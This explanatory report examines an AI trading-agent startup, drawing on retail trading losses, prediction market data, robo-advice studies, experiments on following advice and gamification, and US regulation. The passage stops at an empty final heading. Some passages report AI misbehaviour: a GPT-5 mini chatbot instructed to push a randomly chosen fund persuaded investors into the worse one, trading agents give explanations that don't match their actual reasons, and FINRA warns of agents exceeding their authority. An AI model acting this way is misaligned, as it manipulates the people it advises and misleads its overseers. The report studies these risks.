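The Indian figures also allow a rough test of Robson's promise that Catalyst's agents will find cheaper ways to trade. The average trader paid ₹31,628 in transaction costs, and Outlook Money reports that about 440,000 people made money before costs but lost money after them. If trading had been free:

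- The average loss would have been about ₹85,000 instead of ₹117,000.
- About 82 percent of traders would have lost money instead of 87.7 percent.

Nearly three-quarters of the losses came from the trades themselves, though lower costs would still have helped. In Barber and Odean's study, by contrast, costs explained why active households did worse than inactive ones.

Experience didn't seem to help much either. Around 90 percent of people who kept trading after losing money two years in a row lost again the next year, about the same rate as for everyone. Total losses fell by 18 percent from the previous year, but only because a fifth fewer people traded, and the average loss per person went up slightly.

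Many of these traders could hardly afford their losses. According to The Free Press Journal's *89% Of Young F&O Traders Lose Money, Finds Sebi Study*, nearly three-quarters reported yearly incomes below ₹500,000 (around $5,500), and this group bore 53 percent of the losses. That works out to roughly ₹82,000 each, or at least 16 percent of their reported yearly income.

### Users of prediction markets

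*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades on Polymarket, worth $67 billion. It found that around 69 percent of traders had lost money since 2022, according to a news report carried by The Edge Singapore. The table also includes Kalshi's own ratio of losing to winning users and a Wall Street Journal analysis of Polymarket, both reported by Moneywise, and figures from CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

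| Market | Accounts that lost money | Who took the profits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, since 2022 | About 69% | Top 1% of winners took 76.5% | Akey and colleagues; The Edge Singapore |
| Polymarket, 1.6 million accounts | About 69% | Top 0.1% of accounts took 67% | Moneywise |
| Polymarket, 2026 US midterm elections | More than half | Top 1% of accounts took 91% | CBS News |
| Kalshi | About 74% | Not given | Moneywise |

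The exact share of losers is uncertain. In *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), three of the same researchers put the share of Polymarket users in profit at about 40 percent, which would mean at most 60 percent lost money. The two figures may come from different versions of the data or different ways of counting. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can open several.

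Almost half of the two million Polymarket accounts active since early 2025 had gained or lost less than $10, presumably because their owners were just trying the site out. But more than 100,000 accounts, or about one in twenty, had lost at least $1,000, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*.

Prediction markets may be worse for their users than ordinary sports betting. Finance Magnates' *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report Finds* describes data from the bet-tracking app Juice Reel, covering July 2025 to mid-March 2026, in which the median prediction market user lost 8 percent and the median sportsbook user lost 5 percent. People who track their bets in an app may not be typical. Still, a plausible reason for the gap is that sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who keep winning, while prediction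 markets let them keep trading against everyone else.

How people place their orders also seems to matter. With a limit order, a trader sets a price and waits for someone to accept it, while with a market order, the trader takes the best price available. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly used limit orders and unsuccessful ones used market orders.

The results on Kalshi are similar. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) analyzed more than 400 million trades and estimated that takers, the people who accept prices others have posted, had lost $583.5 million by May 2026, or about 1.8 cents per dollar traded. The data don't fully support the title, though, because the institute had records of trades but not of accounts. It treated every taker as an ordinary user, but some takers are professionals.

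Robson describes an agent that trades exactly when an event happens, which sounds like a market order. Whoever posted the price the agent accepts may well have seen the same news. The agent could post limit orders instead, but they might never fill, or might fill only because someone else knows more. The account records don't show that an unskilled trader would start winning just by switching order types.

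An agent could more easily steer people away from long shots, because a simple warning on the approval screen would do. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones win far too rarely for buyers to break even after fees. For example, a contract that costs 5 cents and pays $1 has to win at least 5 percent of the time for buyers to break even. If it wins only 3 percent of the time, they lose 40 percent of their money on average.

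Some people do seem to have skill. The Jerusalem Post describes research on Polymarket in which 44 percent of the accounts that looked skilled in one sample of events also looked skilled in another. The equivalent figure for actively managed mutual funds was about 10 percent. But profit alone was a poor guide to skill. Only 12 percent of the biggest winners had beaten a benchmark built from 10,000 random simulations of how their bets could have turned out, and about 60 percent of the apparently lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. Akey and colleagues are more cautious. They think the modest month-to-month persistence they found may come from who stays in the sample, since traders who lose badly tend to stop and those who remain look more consistent than traders in general.

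### What changed when software gave the advice

The closest precedent for Catalyst's approval step comes from India. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) examines a broker's robo-adviser, a program that recommends a portfolio. The program proposed trades based on the customer's shares and preferences and made them easy to carry out, but the customer decided whether to go ahead.

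The tool used mean–variance optimization, according to a CFA Institute (2019) summary of the research. This method estimates each share's expected return, how much that return varies, and how closely it moves with the returns of the other shares. It then searches for the mix with the least variance for a given expected return. The tool did not use a language model or try to predict the news.

The people who gained were those who had owned only a few shares. An earlier draft, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (2018), divides customers by how many companies' shares they owned before using the tool:

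| Owned before | Diversification and risk | Performance | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | More diversified, less volatile | Better | Bought more companies' shares |
| More than 10 | Barely changed | No better on average | Increased |

The difference in risk is consistent with the arithmetic of diversification. On the assumptions used earlier for a typical share, moving from three companies to twelve cuts the standard deviation of a portfolio's yearly return from about 28 to 22 percent, and moving from twelve to twenty cuts it by only one more percentage point. People who were already diversified had little to gain from diversifying further, yet they traded more, and any extra trading costs reduced their returns.

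The tool also weakened some bad habits in both groups, including the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. So people can benefit from proposals they are free to reject, at least when a simple and reliable method generates them.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement the tool caused, because customers chose whether to use it. D'Acunto and colleagues found that adopters were similar to other customers in age and similar respects but were more active and had more money invested. In the draft, adopters had also been getting better returns for the risk they took. An (2018), in *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"*, raised questions about inferring cause and effect by comparing adopters before and after they started using the tool. Someone who tries a new tool may have just decided to take their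 savings seriously, and might have bought shares in more companies anyway.

*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), an American study, found similar benefits for people who had managed their own investments and then moved to a service combining software with human advisers. These investors ended up with fewer individual shares and actively managed funds, and more money in cheap index funds. Their returns improved relative to their risk, mainly because the risk fell. Utkus worked at Vanguard, which sells index funds, but the theory of diversification would predict the same result.

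Neither tool closely resembles a trading agent, because both moved people toward broad portfolios and didn't try to profit from a prediction about a drought or an election. The results support an agent that spreads someone's money across more assets, but give almost no support to one that helps them trade perpetual futures.

Records of people using AI agents are still limited. The high fees in DX Research Group's memecoin contest make its results a poor guide to ordinary trading, and Robinhood's figures for its agent accounts cover customers, deposits and trading volume but not returns.

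Bloomberg's analysis found that accounts that looked automated took much of the profit on Polymarket. Everyday investors who automate may still not do well, because professional traders can spend far more on automation. The Roosevelt Institute cites one firm that spends over $200,000 a year on data feeds, servers and AI coding agents. The average Robinhood agent account holds less than 1 percent of that amount.

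### Power traders and everyday investors

Most power traders, the group Catalyst chose for its pilot, would probably gain more by trading less than by trading better. In Barber and Odean's data, the most active households could have earned about 7 percentage points more a year by trading as little as the least active. None of the AI models in the trials described earlier showed a reliable gain. The Indian options traders would have avoided their entire average loss by not trading options, whereas free trading would have reduced it by only about a quarter.

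A small group of power traders are skilled, and they could use an agent to reach more markets and act faster. They may be among Catalyst's most enthusiastic users. But in a prediction market, their profits come from other people's losses, so if Catalyst brings power traders and everyday investors to the same contracts, the power traders may do well partly at the everyday investors' expense.

Everyday investors who own shares in two or three companies have the most to gain from trading better, which would mean making a handful of trades to spread their money out. People who already own a broad fund have much less to gain, and their main risk is that an entertaining app turns them into active traders. In the 1990s, the average household trailed the market by 1.5 percentage points a year, while the most active households trailed it by 6.5.

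If Catalyst's users are like the Indian adopters, they will tend to be people who already trade a lot. The waitlist gives the company an unusual chance to test whether its agents help these users. It could admit people at random and, with their permission, compare the brokerage accounts of those admitted with the accounts of those still waiting. Because both groups would have chosen to sign up, a difference in their results would be much better evidence than a comparison of users with everyone else. The company would have to keep counting people who quit, since those who lost money would be the most likely to leave.

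## Experiments on people who trade with software's help

Researchers running an experiment can randomly assign who gets which advice or which version of an app, which lets them separate the effect of a tool from the habits of the people who choose it. Account records can't fully do this. Several experiments are relevant to two of Catalyst's assurances: that a human has to accept before anything happens, and that investing safely can be as much fun as sports gambling.

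### Whether people catch bad advice

An approval step protects users only if they turn down bad proposals. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this with 3,700 people online in April and May 2026. Those who played investors set up a small savings plan, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units for each purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

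Each investor had a correct choice of fund, however the index performed. The second fund was better for someone who invested 100 units at a time, who kept the equivalent of 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 units there and 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 in the first. For someone who invested 50 units at a time, the first fund was better, by 43.7 units to 42.7.

Without advice, 64 percent chose the better fund. Other investors first talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one of the funds, picked at random. A third group talked to another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The table shows how many chose the better fund:

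| Source of advice | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by "your bank" | 90% | 35% |
| Person earning a commission | 80% | 49% |

When the researchers asked the same model neutrally, it picked the better fund 99 percent of the time, so the chatbot's bad advice didn't come from poor arithmetic. People who said they worked as financial advisers had more influence than the untrained participants but less than the chatbot.

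Telling investors in the second row that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice made no measurable difference. The researchers didn't say which fund paid the bonus, so a more specific warning might have worked better. But Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 shopping study by Salvi and others, in which labeling products as sponsored didn't significantly weaken a persuasive chatbot's influence.

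At the index's average growth rate, choosing the wrong fund cost at most about 9 pence. People with real savings at risk might have used a calculator. But comparing two funds is far easier than judging a proposal to trade wheat futures.

Every investor in this experiment made the final decision, but the quality of their choices depended mostly on what the chatbot's owner had told it to promote. That makes Catalyst's undisclosed fees more important, since they affect which trades the company wants users to accept. Nothing suggests that Catalyst tells its agents to promote bad trades.

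People may also fail to notice when one adviser is better than another. In the lab study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), an AI adviser with accurate information about a person's preferences led to better decisions than one without it, but participants couldn't tell the two apart.

### How far people follow a recommendation

Most people move part of the way toward advice rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each employee then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio, both of which OpenAI models had produced in 2024 from the same information.

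After seeing the advice, 81 percent changed their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved toward the recommendation, typically about halfway. Overall, 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's choices. If one recommended portfolio held 50 percentage points more in risky products than the other, people who saw it would hold about 18 points more than people who saw the other. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no measurable effect on the return they could expect for that risk.

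*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), by the Behavioural Insights Team, describes an experiment comparing human and AI advisers for the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the province's investment regulator. In the experiment, 7,771 Canadians divided an imaginary $20,000 among shares, fixed-income investments such as bonds, and cash. Some got no advice. The rest got either a sound or a clearly unsuitable suggestion from a human, an AI tool, or a human using an AI tool.

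People followed the human with an AI tool most closely, deviating 8.9 percent less from that adviser's suggestions than from those of the human alone. This difference didn't meet the researchers' strict standard for ruling out chance. There was no clear difference in how closely people followed the human alone and the AI alone, and no sign that they were better at resisting bad advice from one source than from another.

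The soundness of the advice mattered more. The table shows the share of the money that people put into shares:

| Type of investor | No advice | Sound advice | Unsound advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 28% (advised 20%) | 45% (advised 75%) |
| Balanced | 41% | 47% (advised 60%) | 35% (advised 20%) |
| Growth | 57% | 63% (advised 80%) | 50% (advised 15%) |

Compared with people who got no advice, those who got sound advice moved 26 to 47 percent of the way toward it, and those who got unsound advice moved 17 to 29 percent. People followed the unsound advice somewhat less, but it still led conservative investors to put an extra $2,000 into shares.

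The Behavioural Insights Team also reports that people stayed 74 percent closer to sound suggestions than to unsound ones. That figure overstates how well they spotted bad advice, because the unsound suggestions were further from what people chose without advice.

A result from the first round of the experiment is more worrying for Catalyst. The unsound advice in that round was to hold 20 percent in cash, which happened to be roughly what people already wanted, and they followed it more closely than the sound advice. People seem least likely to notice that advice is bad when it fits their preferences. Catalyst's users are supposed to bring their own thesis, so the trades its agents propose will usually fit what the user already believes.

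If an app offers only accept and reject buttons, someone who would have moved a third of the way toward a proposal has to take all of it or none. Letting users reduce the size of a trade before accepting it would be an easy improvement.

### Rejecting software after a mistake

People can also trust software too little. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people tolerate an algorithm's errors less than a human's. In later work that Choi and colleagues summarize, people resisted algorithms less when they kept some control over the final decision. An approval step may therefore make people more willing to use a trading agent, whether or not it makes them safer.

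Mistakes are hard to recognize in trading because good decisions often lose money. Suppose an agent makes money on 55 percent of its trades, which would be impressive. Over 20 trades, it still has about a two in three chance of losing three times in a row at some point. A user who gave up after three straight losses would probably abandon a good agent.

Yang and colleagues ran a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, in which customers invested money from the researchers in personal loans. Customers followed AI-based advice more closely when a banker had the final say over it, especially for riskier loans. The experiment included 137 customers, according to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work.

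The banker's involvement didn't make the advice worse, and customers earned more because they followed it. But a further online experiment suggested that people responded to a human's involvement because it was emotionally reassuring, not because they believed the advice was better. That reassurance could also make them follow bad advice. In Catalyst's product, the user is the only human who checks a trade, as far as anyone outside the company knows.

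### What would make an approval informative

None of these experiments had people approve one order after another for weeks, as an active user of a trading agent would. The nearest evidence on habit is a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), which Yang and colleagues cite. In that study, recruiters who trusted a high-quality AI too much would "fall asleep at the wheel" and get worse at screening résumés.

Something similar would probably happen with small trades. Suppose an agent proposes $100 trades, one proposal in fifty is bad, and a bad one costs the user $2. Even a user who catches every bad proposal saves an average of only 4 cents per check. If each check takes 30 seconds, careful reading saves $4.80 an hour. Many people would sensibly stop reading, and they'd be used to tapping "accept" by the time a much worse proposal came along.

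The farmer, by contrast, has only one trade to approve, and if the agent mistakenly proposed buying futures instead of selling them, the farmer could end up $20,000 short. A company could therefore let small trades within a limit set by the user go through automatically, and require a proper review only for larger or unfamiliar ones. Robinhood's customers can already turn approvals off, but that removes the check from large trades as well.

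An informative approval screen would start with the dollar amount at risk. It would show "if the price falls 10 percent, you will lose all $1,000" instead of "ten times leverage," which means little to a beginner.

The screen should also give a reason to refuse the trade. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, half the participants saw a short explanation that covered only the logic behind the recommended portfolio, and it had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the advice. A more useful explanation for the farmer would be: "Refuse this trade if you might harvest much less than 20,000 bushels. With 12,000 bushels and corn at $5.00, you would end up with $50,000."

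The company could ask a second model to write these objections. GPT-5 mini could identify the better fund almost every time when nobody had told it which one to promote, so a separate model with neutral instructions might catch some bad proposals. None of these experiments tested a second opinion, and the two models could make the same mistakes.

Users also need time to think. Pausing might barely reduce their returns, since trading within minutes of the news brought no measurable gain in Wang's backtest. When speed matters, users could approve the whole plan, including its worst case, the day before, and the plan could expire after a week.

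Changing incentives may also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) changed how 180 participants earned rewards for decisions they made with an AI's help, and the change significantly reduced overreliance on its advice. It isn't clear how a trading app would do the same, since its users already lose money when they accept bad trades.

### Points, prizes and popular stocks

Zheng's comparison with sports gambling raises a different problem, because the features that make an app fun may also make people trade more. Regulators have tested many of these features. In a trial published by the OSC (2022), 2,430 participants (according to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca) traded stocks with $10,000 in play money. Some earned points for trading, and others saw a list of the most-traded stocks.

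The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran a larger trial. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), in *Digital engagement practices*, gave 9,140 people the equivalent of 50 pence to invest for five minutes in an imitation trading app. A follow-up trial with 3,509 Canadians, which the OSC's *Gamification Revisited* describes, added social features such as posts from other traders. Each trial compared people who saw a feature with people who used a plain version of the app:

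| Feature | Trial | Number of trades | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points worth almost nothing | OSC, first trial | 39% more | Not given |
| List of most-traded stocks | OSC, first trial | No clear change | 14% more likely to trade the listed stocks |
| Points and a prize draw | Gathergood and colleagues | 12% more | Risky trades up from 36% to 38% of the total |
| Frequent notifications | Gathergood and colleagues | 11% more | Risky trades up from 36% to about 40% |
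| Flashing prices | Gathergood and colleagues | No clear change | 10% fewer looks at risk information |
| Ranking of traders | Gathergood and colleagues | No clear change | 6% more shares bought |
| Ranking of traders | OSC, second trial | 14% fewer | Not given |
| Feed of other traders' posts | OSC, second trial | No clear change | 12% more trading in promoted stocks |
| Option to copy a trader | OSC, second trial | No clear change | 18% more trading in promoted stocks |

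Very small incentives changed people's behavior. The FCA's £10 prize was awarded by chance among about 10,000 people, so a participant's average winnings were a tenth of a penny. Points may have had a larger effect in the Canadian trial because trading there was free, whereas participants in the FCA trial paid 2 percent of the value of each trade.

People in the FCA trial could also earn money by typing out short codes for a penny each. Each of the four features reduced the number of codes they completed by between 8 and 25 percent. People shown the features gave the app more attention but didn't look at the risk information more often.

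None of the features made the average person's final portfolio riskier. But among people aged 18 to 34, a group that many trading apps attract, every feature except flashing prices made final portfolios riskier.

Gathergood and colleagues found no effect on people's returns, but their trial was too small to detect one. Notifications led to 1.5 extra trades, and each extra trade lowered returns by about 0.1 percentage points, so notifications should have lowered returns by about 0.15 points. Returns varied so much by chance that the trial would usually have missed a difference of less than about 2 points between groups.

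All three trials used short sessions and little or no real money, and none measured whether the effects lasted afterwards. Short sessions may also encourage trading, because participants have little else to do. Even people with the plain version of the FCA's app averaged 13.6 trades, although the best strategy was to stop after making their first choices.

Many participants weren't investors and took part because the researchers paid them. Catalyst's users will have chosen to trade, and may respond more strongly. In an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican that Gathergood and colleagues cite, badges and congratulations increased trading by 5.2 percent overall, but by 12.5 percent among people who said they liked such features.

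Studies of real accounts found similar effects. According to Gathergood and colleagues, a 2022 study by Moss found that notifications about price moves of 5 percent raised trading by Robinhood's customers by 25 percent shortly afterward. Another study, of a large broker's records, found that notifications led people to use more leverage. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws* describes later FCA research in which users of apps with more of these features tended to trade more and often earned less. That could partly be because such apps attract different people.

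Some of this evidence supports Zheng. In a French experiment by Broihanne (2023), which Gathergood and colleagues also describe, people took more risk when badges rewarded a risky portfolio and less when they rewarded a safe one. Catalyst could reward users for spreading their money out or for going a month without trading. Those rewards would make investing a little more enjoyable, though probably not as much fun as sports gambling. They would also cost the company money if it charges by trading volume.

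### Copying other traders

Apps can also make trading more exciting by showing users who has made the most money and letting them copy that person. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) tested this with 176 students in Germany. In each of two rounds, every student chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it. The riskiest asset could rise quickly, but in every period it had a 4 percent chance of crashing to half its starting price. Someone who held it for ten periods had about a one in three chance of a crash.

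Before the second round, some students saw a ranking of how earlier participants had done, with the highest earners at the top. Others saw the same ranking and could also copy someone on it:

| Second round | Chose the riskiest asset |
|---|---|
| No information about others | 32% |
| Ranking only | 48% |
| Ranking and a copy button | 65%, including those who copied someone who had chosen it |

The ranking encouraged risk because the people at the top had mostly taken a big risk and been lucky. Of the 17 students who copied someone, 12 copied the top earner. Students who had seemed more cautious in an earlier test were, if anything, more likely to copy, but a sample of 48 is too small to be sure.

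The students who could copy others earned the most on average, but only by luck. The top earner unexpectedly switched to a moderate asset in the second round and did well with it. A company that reported only profits could have presented this as proof that copying works.

The sessions took about 45 minutes, and students earned an average of €11.66. Real traders stand to lose more, which might make them more careful, but they also rarely get such a clear description of the risks. Catalyst hasn't said whether users will see each other's strategies or results. If they can, the company should show typical results alongside the best ones. In the experiment, 29 percent of the students with a copy button looked only at the top five earners, so they never saw how badly the riskiest asset could turn out.

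### Education and warnings

The copy-trading experiment included something like the educational tools that Catalyst says it is building. Before choosing, students received a full description of every asset and could simulate its price as many times as they liked. They still took much more risk once they saw the ranking. Because every group had the simulator, the experiment can't show whether the simulator helped, but it didn't cancel out the effect of seeing other people's winnings.

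Financial knowledge may offer some protection. In the FCA trial, flashing prices and trader rankings increased trading more among people with low financial literacy. But the trial only measured literacy and didn't teach it, so other differences between people with high and low literacy may explain the result. A finance course might raise someone's test score without making them better at ignoring notifications.

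Researchers have tested warnings more directly against fraud. In an online simulation for the OSC, people invested 22 percent more in scams that used AI than in conventional ones. The researchers also tried preparing people before they encountered a scam ("inoculation"), which the regulator presents as a way to protect investors. Recognizing a scam is simpler than judging a legitimate but unsuitable trade, so a warning that works for one may not work for the other.

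Catalyst could test its lessons cheaply by having the app ask some users, just before they accept a trade, how much they could lose, and comparing their answers with the correct figure. If people who had taken a lesson were no more accurate a month later than people who hadn't, the lesson would need changing.

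## What the rules require and who bears a loss

When a user accepts a bad trade, the law determines whether anyone else is responsible. The United States has no separate license for trading agents. Its regulators apply rules written for human advisers and brokers, so a company's duties depend on what its software trades, whether the software gives advice, and how much of the order process it handles.

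### Which regulator is in charge

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares, bonds and options on shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and most other derivatives, including prediction market contracts. Robson's agents, which compare several ways to trade one thesis, could easily cross that boundary. For the user who expects a drought, the choices might be:

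| Way to trade on the drought | Regulator | A firm that gives advice may be | A firm that passes on orders may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a grain company | SEC | An investment adviser | A broker |
| A wheat future | CFTC | A commodity trading advisor | An introducing broker |
| A prediction market contract on the harvest | CFTC | A commodity trading advisor | An introducing broker |

A company that offered all three might have to register with both agencies or find registered partners. For crypto, the responsible agency depends on the coin. The agencies have issued joint guidance on which digital assets each one regulates, but it lacks the force of permanent policy, Traders Union reports. On 11 March 2026 they also agreed to coordinate their examinations and consult each other on investigations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). That may spare companies some contradictory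 demands, though each agency still has its own rules.

### When software becomes an adviser

An investment adviser is a person or firm in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide, concludes that an agent that generates advice could meet this definition. Compensation can be indirect, so a percentage of trading volume would probably count, just as a subscription would.

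The law exempts publishers, and in 1985 the Supreme Court held that this exemption covered newsletters that gave every reader the same impersonal advice. Catalyst's agents are supposed to answer an individual's request about their own money, which is much harder to call publishing.

The CFTC has a similar exemption for advisers who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to each client's circumstances, including how much of the physical commodity the client holds. An agent that ignored the farmer's 20,000 bushels would therefore have a better claim to the exemption than one that used them to work out the right hedge.

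A registered investment adviser owes its clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. It must consider each client's goals, risk tolerance and need for cash, and it can't put its own interests first. A broker that recommends securities to everyday investors must follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that requires it to weigh costs and reasonably available alternatives. That rule wouldn't cover the farmer's corn futures, which aren't securities.

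Debevoise warns that a firm will struggle to show it met these duties if it can't explain why its software chose a particular investment. Asking the model for its reasons may not be enough, because there is evidence that trading agents' explanations don't reliably match what drives their decisions. The firm remains responsible either way, and Debevoise says it can't defend itself by blaming the AI.

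### When passing on an order makes a firm a broker

Securities law defines a broker as anyone in the business of "effecting" transactions for other people. Courts look for signs such as holding customers' money, routing orders, recommending trades and earning a commission on each trade.

Software that does little of this can fall outside the definition. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claim that Coinbase had acted as an unregistered broker through its wallet app. Coinbase didn't hold the wallet users' assets or have discretion over how their trades went through, and the judge found that comparing prices across exchanges wasn't enough to make it a broker. Cooley's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Self-Custodial Crypto-Wallet Application* (2026) describes the ruling. The ruling would help Catalyst defend a price-comparison tool, but an agent that also chooses the trade does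 much more than compare prices.

For futures, the equivalent is an introducing broker, which solicits or accepts orders for compensation and passes them to a firm that holds the customer's money. Cooley notes that regulators have interpreted "soliciting or accepting" broadly.

### Approving each trade or giving the agent discretion

A user's approval changes who authorized a trade. It doesn't change who thought of it. The farmer's request could take three forms:

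| What the farmer does | What the software decides | How the law would probably treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Types "sell four December corn contracts at $4.50" | Nothing | The farmer's own order |
| Types "protect my 20,000 bushels" and accepts a proposed trade | The contract, month and size | Advice, with the farmer authorizing the trade |
| Types "protect my harvest until October" and turns approvals off | The contract, month, size and timing | Advice and discretion |

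Catalyst promises that users will "simply state an intent", which puts it in at least the second row. If users have to tap "accept", it stays out of the third row, but it would still be giving advice.

A futures broker needs the customer either to specify the exact contract and amount or to authorize the broker in writing to trade without asking. Brokers regulated by the SEC also need written authority for discretionary trading, unless the customer has named the security and the amount and left only the price and time to the broker. Permission to choose the price and time normally expires at the end of the day.

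This matters for Robson's idea of trading at the moment an event happens. If a user approves in advance an order to buy 100 named contracts at up to 35 cents each when a drought warning comes out, the software only has to apply a rule. If the agent chooses the contract when the warning arrives, or judges for itself whether a news story counts as a warning, it looks much more like a manager with discretion.

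### The Phantom letter and the SEC staff statement

To support Liquid's view that it needn't register, Franklyn Wang pointed The Block to guidance from both agencies, including a CFTC no-action letter to Phantom, which makes a crypto wallet whose users control their own assets. In a no-action letter, an agency's staff promise not to recommend enforcement on a particular set of facts. TradeInformer's *CFTC gives Phantom wallet no-action relief on introducing broker registration* notes that such a letter isn't a binding rule or a formal approval.

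The SEC's staff followed with a statement about crypto trading interfaces, which Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026) reprints in full. The two documents have different terms:

| | CFTC staff letter, 17 March 2026 | SEC staff statement, 13 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it | Phantom | Any provider that meets the conditions |
| What users can trade | Derivatives on CFTC-regulated exchanges | Crypto assets that are securities, from the user's own wallet |
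| Advice | No express "buy" or "sell" signals | No recommendations or advice |
| Orders | No discretion over routing or execution | No discretion, and no taking or routing of orders |
| Customers' assets | Phantom can't hold or control them | The provider can't hold or have access to them |
| Income | Fees from users and a share of partners' revenue | A fixed charge to the user that doesn't depend on the product, route or venue |
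| Duration | Until the CFTC issues rules or guidance on software providers | Five years, unless the Commission acts sooner |

Phantom must also meet several other conditions, which Valdez, Yatter and colleagues (2026), in *What the CFTC’s New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets*, list:

- Users must get a risk statement and a disclosure of Phantom's fees, partners and conflicts of interest.
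- They must have their own account or membership with the exchange or broker and be able to reach it without Phantom.
- Phantom must follow the marketing rules for registered introducing brokers, keep records, and report any insolvency.
- Nobody with a disqualifying record, such as certain criminal convictions, can run the company or solicit users.
- Phantom must accept the CFTC's jurisdiction, and it and each partner must agree to be jointly and severally liable for its violations. This means either of them could have to pay the full amount.

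The SEC staff's conditions are mostly about keeping the software neutral:

- Users must be able to change any default setting, and the provider must offer educational material and not push specific trades.
- Users must be able to see other available routes for a trade and sort them by objective factors such as price or speed. The software can't call a route the "best price" or the "most reliable".
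- The software must run on objective parameters that the provider discloses in advance and outsiders can verify.
- The provider must vet trading venues by objective standards. If it owns one, it must disclose this and connect to it on the same terms as any outside interface.
- It must disclose its fees, conflicts, default settings and security measures, and state prominently that it isn't registered with the SEC for this activity.

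Liquid fits part of this description because it doesn't hold users' assets and users must confirm every trade. But the Phantom letter applies only to Phantom, and Valdez and colleagues note that it doesn't address decentralized exchanges, which run on blockchain software. Liquid sends orders to three of these exchanges: Hyperliquid, Lighter and Ostium. It also routes the orders itself, which the SEC statement doesn't allow.

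Wang told The Block that Co-Invest would have served its purpose if people asked whether to buy a memecoin and it told them not to. That answer would be useful, but it would also be advice. SEC staff have said typical memecoins aren't securities, so advice about them might not matter to the SEC, but the same advice about a company's shares would. Both documents cover only broker registration, so they don't settle whether Liquid or Catalyst needs to register as an adviser.

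Liquid may have other legal arguments that it hasn't published. On the ones it has cited, its position looks weak.

Catalyst would have even more trouble if its agents work as Robson describes, because choosing the cheapest instrument for a user's thesis is close to the definition of a recommendation. A language model would also struggle to meet the SEC staff's requirement for verifiable software, since it can answer the same question differently each time. Catalyst could use a model to interpret the request and ordinary software to prepare the order, but choosing the trade would still be advice, whichever part did it.

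### What FINRA has said about agents

American brokers regulate themselves through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool, according to *GenAI*, part of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report. FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed what the user authorized, or pursue badly designed goals at investors' expense. It suggests that firms consider where a human should check the agent and how to record and restrict its actions.

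*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 FINRA blog post by Ruppert, lists "trade execution agents" among the types of AI agent that brokers were starting to explore. The post adds no new requirements.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA's suggested practices include keeping detailed logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and giving agents no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

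Taken literally, the last of these would rule out Robinhood's agents. But FINRA was probably thinking of agents that brokers use internally, and these are suggestions, not rules. A broker that lets an agent trade should still expect to explain why. The SEC also plans new reviews of how brokers follow Regulation Best Interest, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

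### Catalyst's own status

It is unconfirmed whether Catalyst has registered with any of these bodies. The registers are free to search. The SEC's adviser database covers advisers, FINRA's BrokerCheck covers brokers, and the National Futures Association's BASIC database covers firms registered with the CFTC.

Searching for the brand name can mislead, because firms register under their legal names. Catalyst Capital Advisors, for example, is an unrelated mutual fund manager. Users can look for the startup's legal name in its terms of service and search for that. If the search finds nothing, the company may still be operating lawfully, since a registered partner could be doing the regulated work or an exemption could apply. Users should then find out which firm holds their money and which one owes them a duty of care.

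### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

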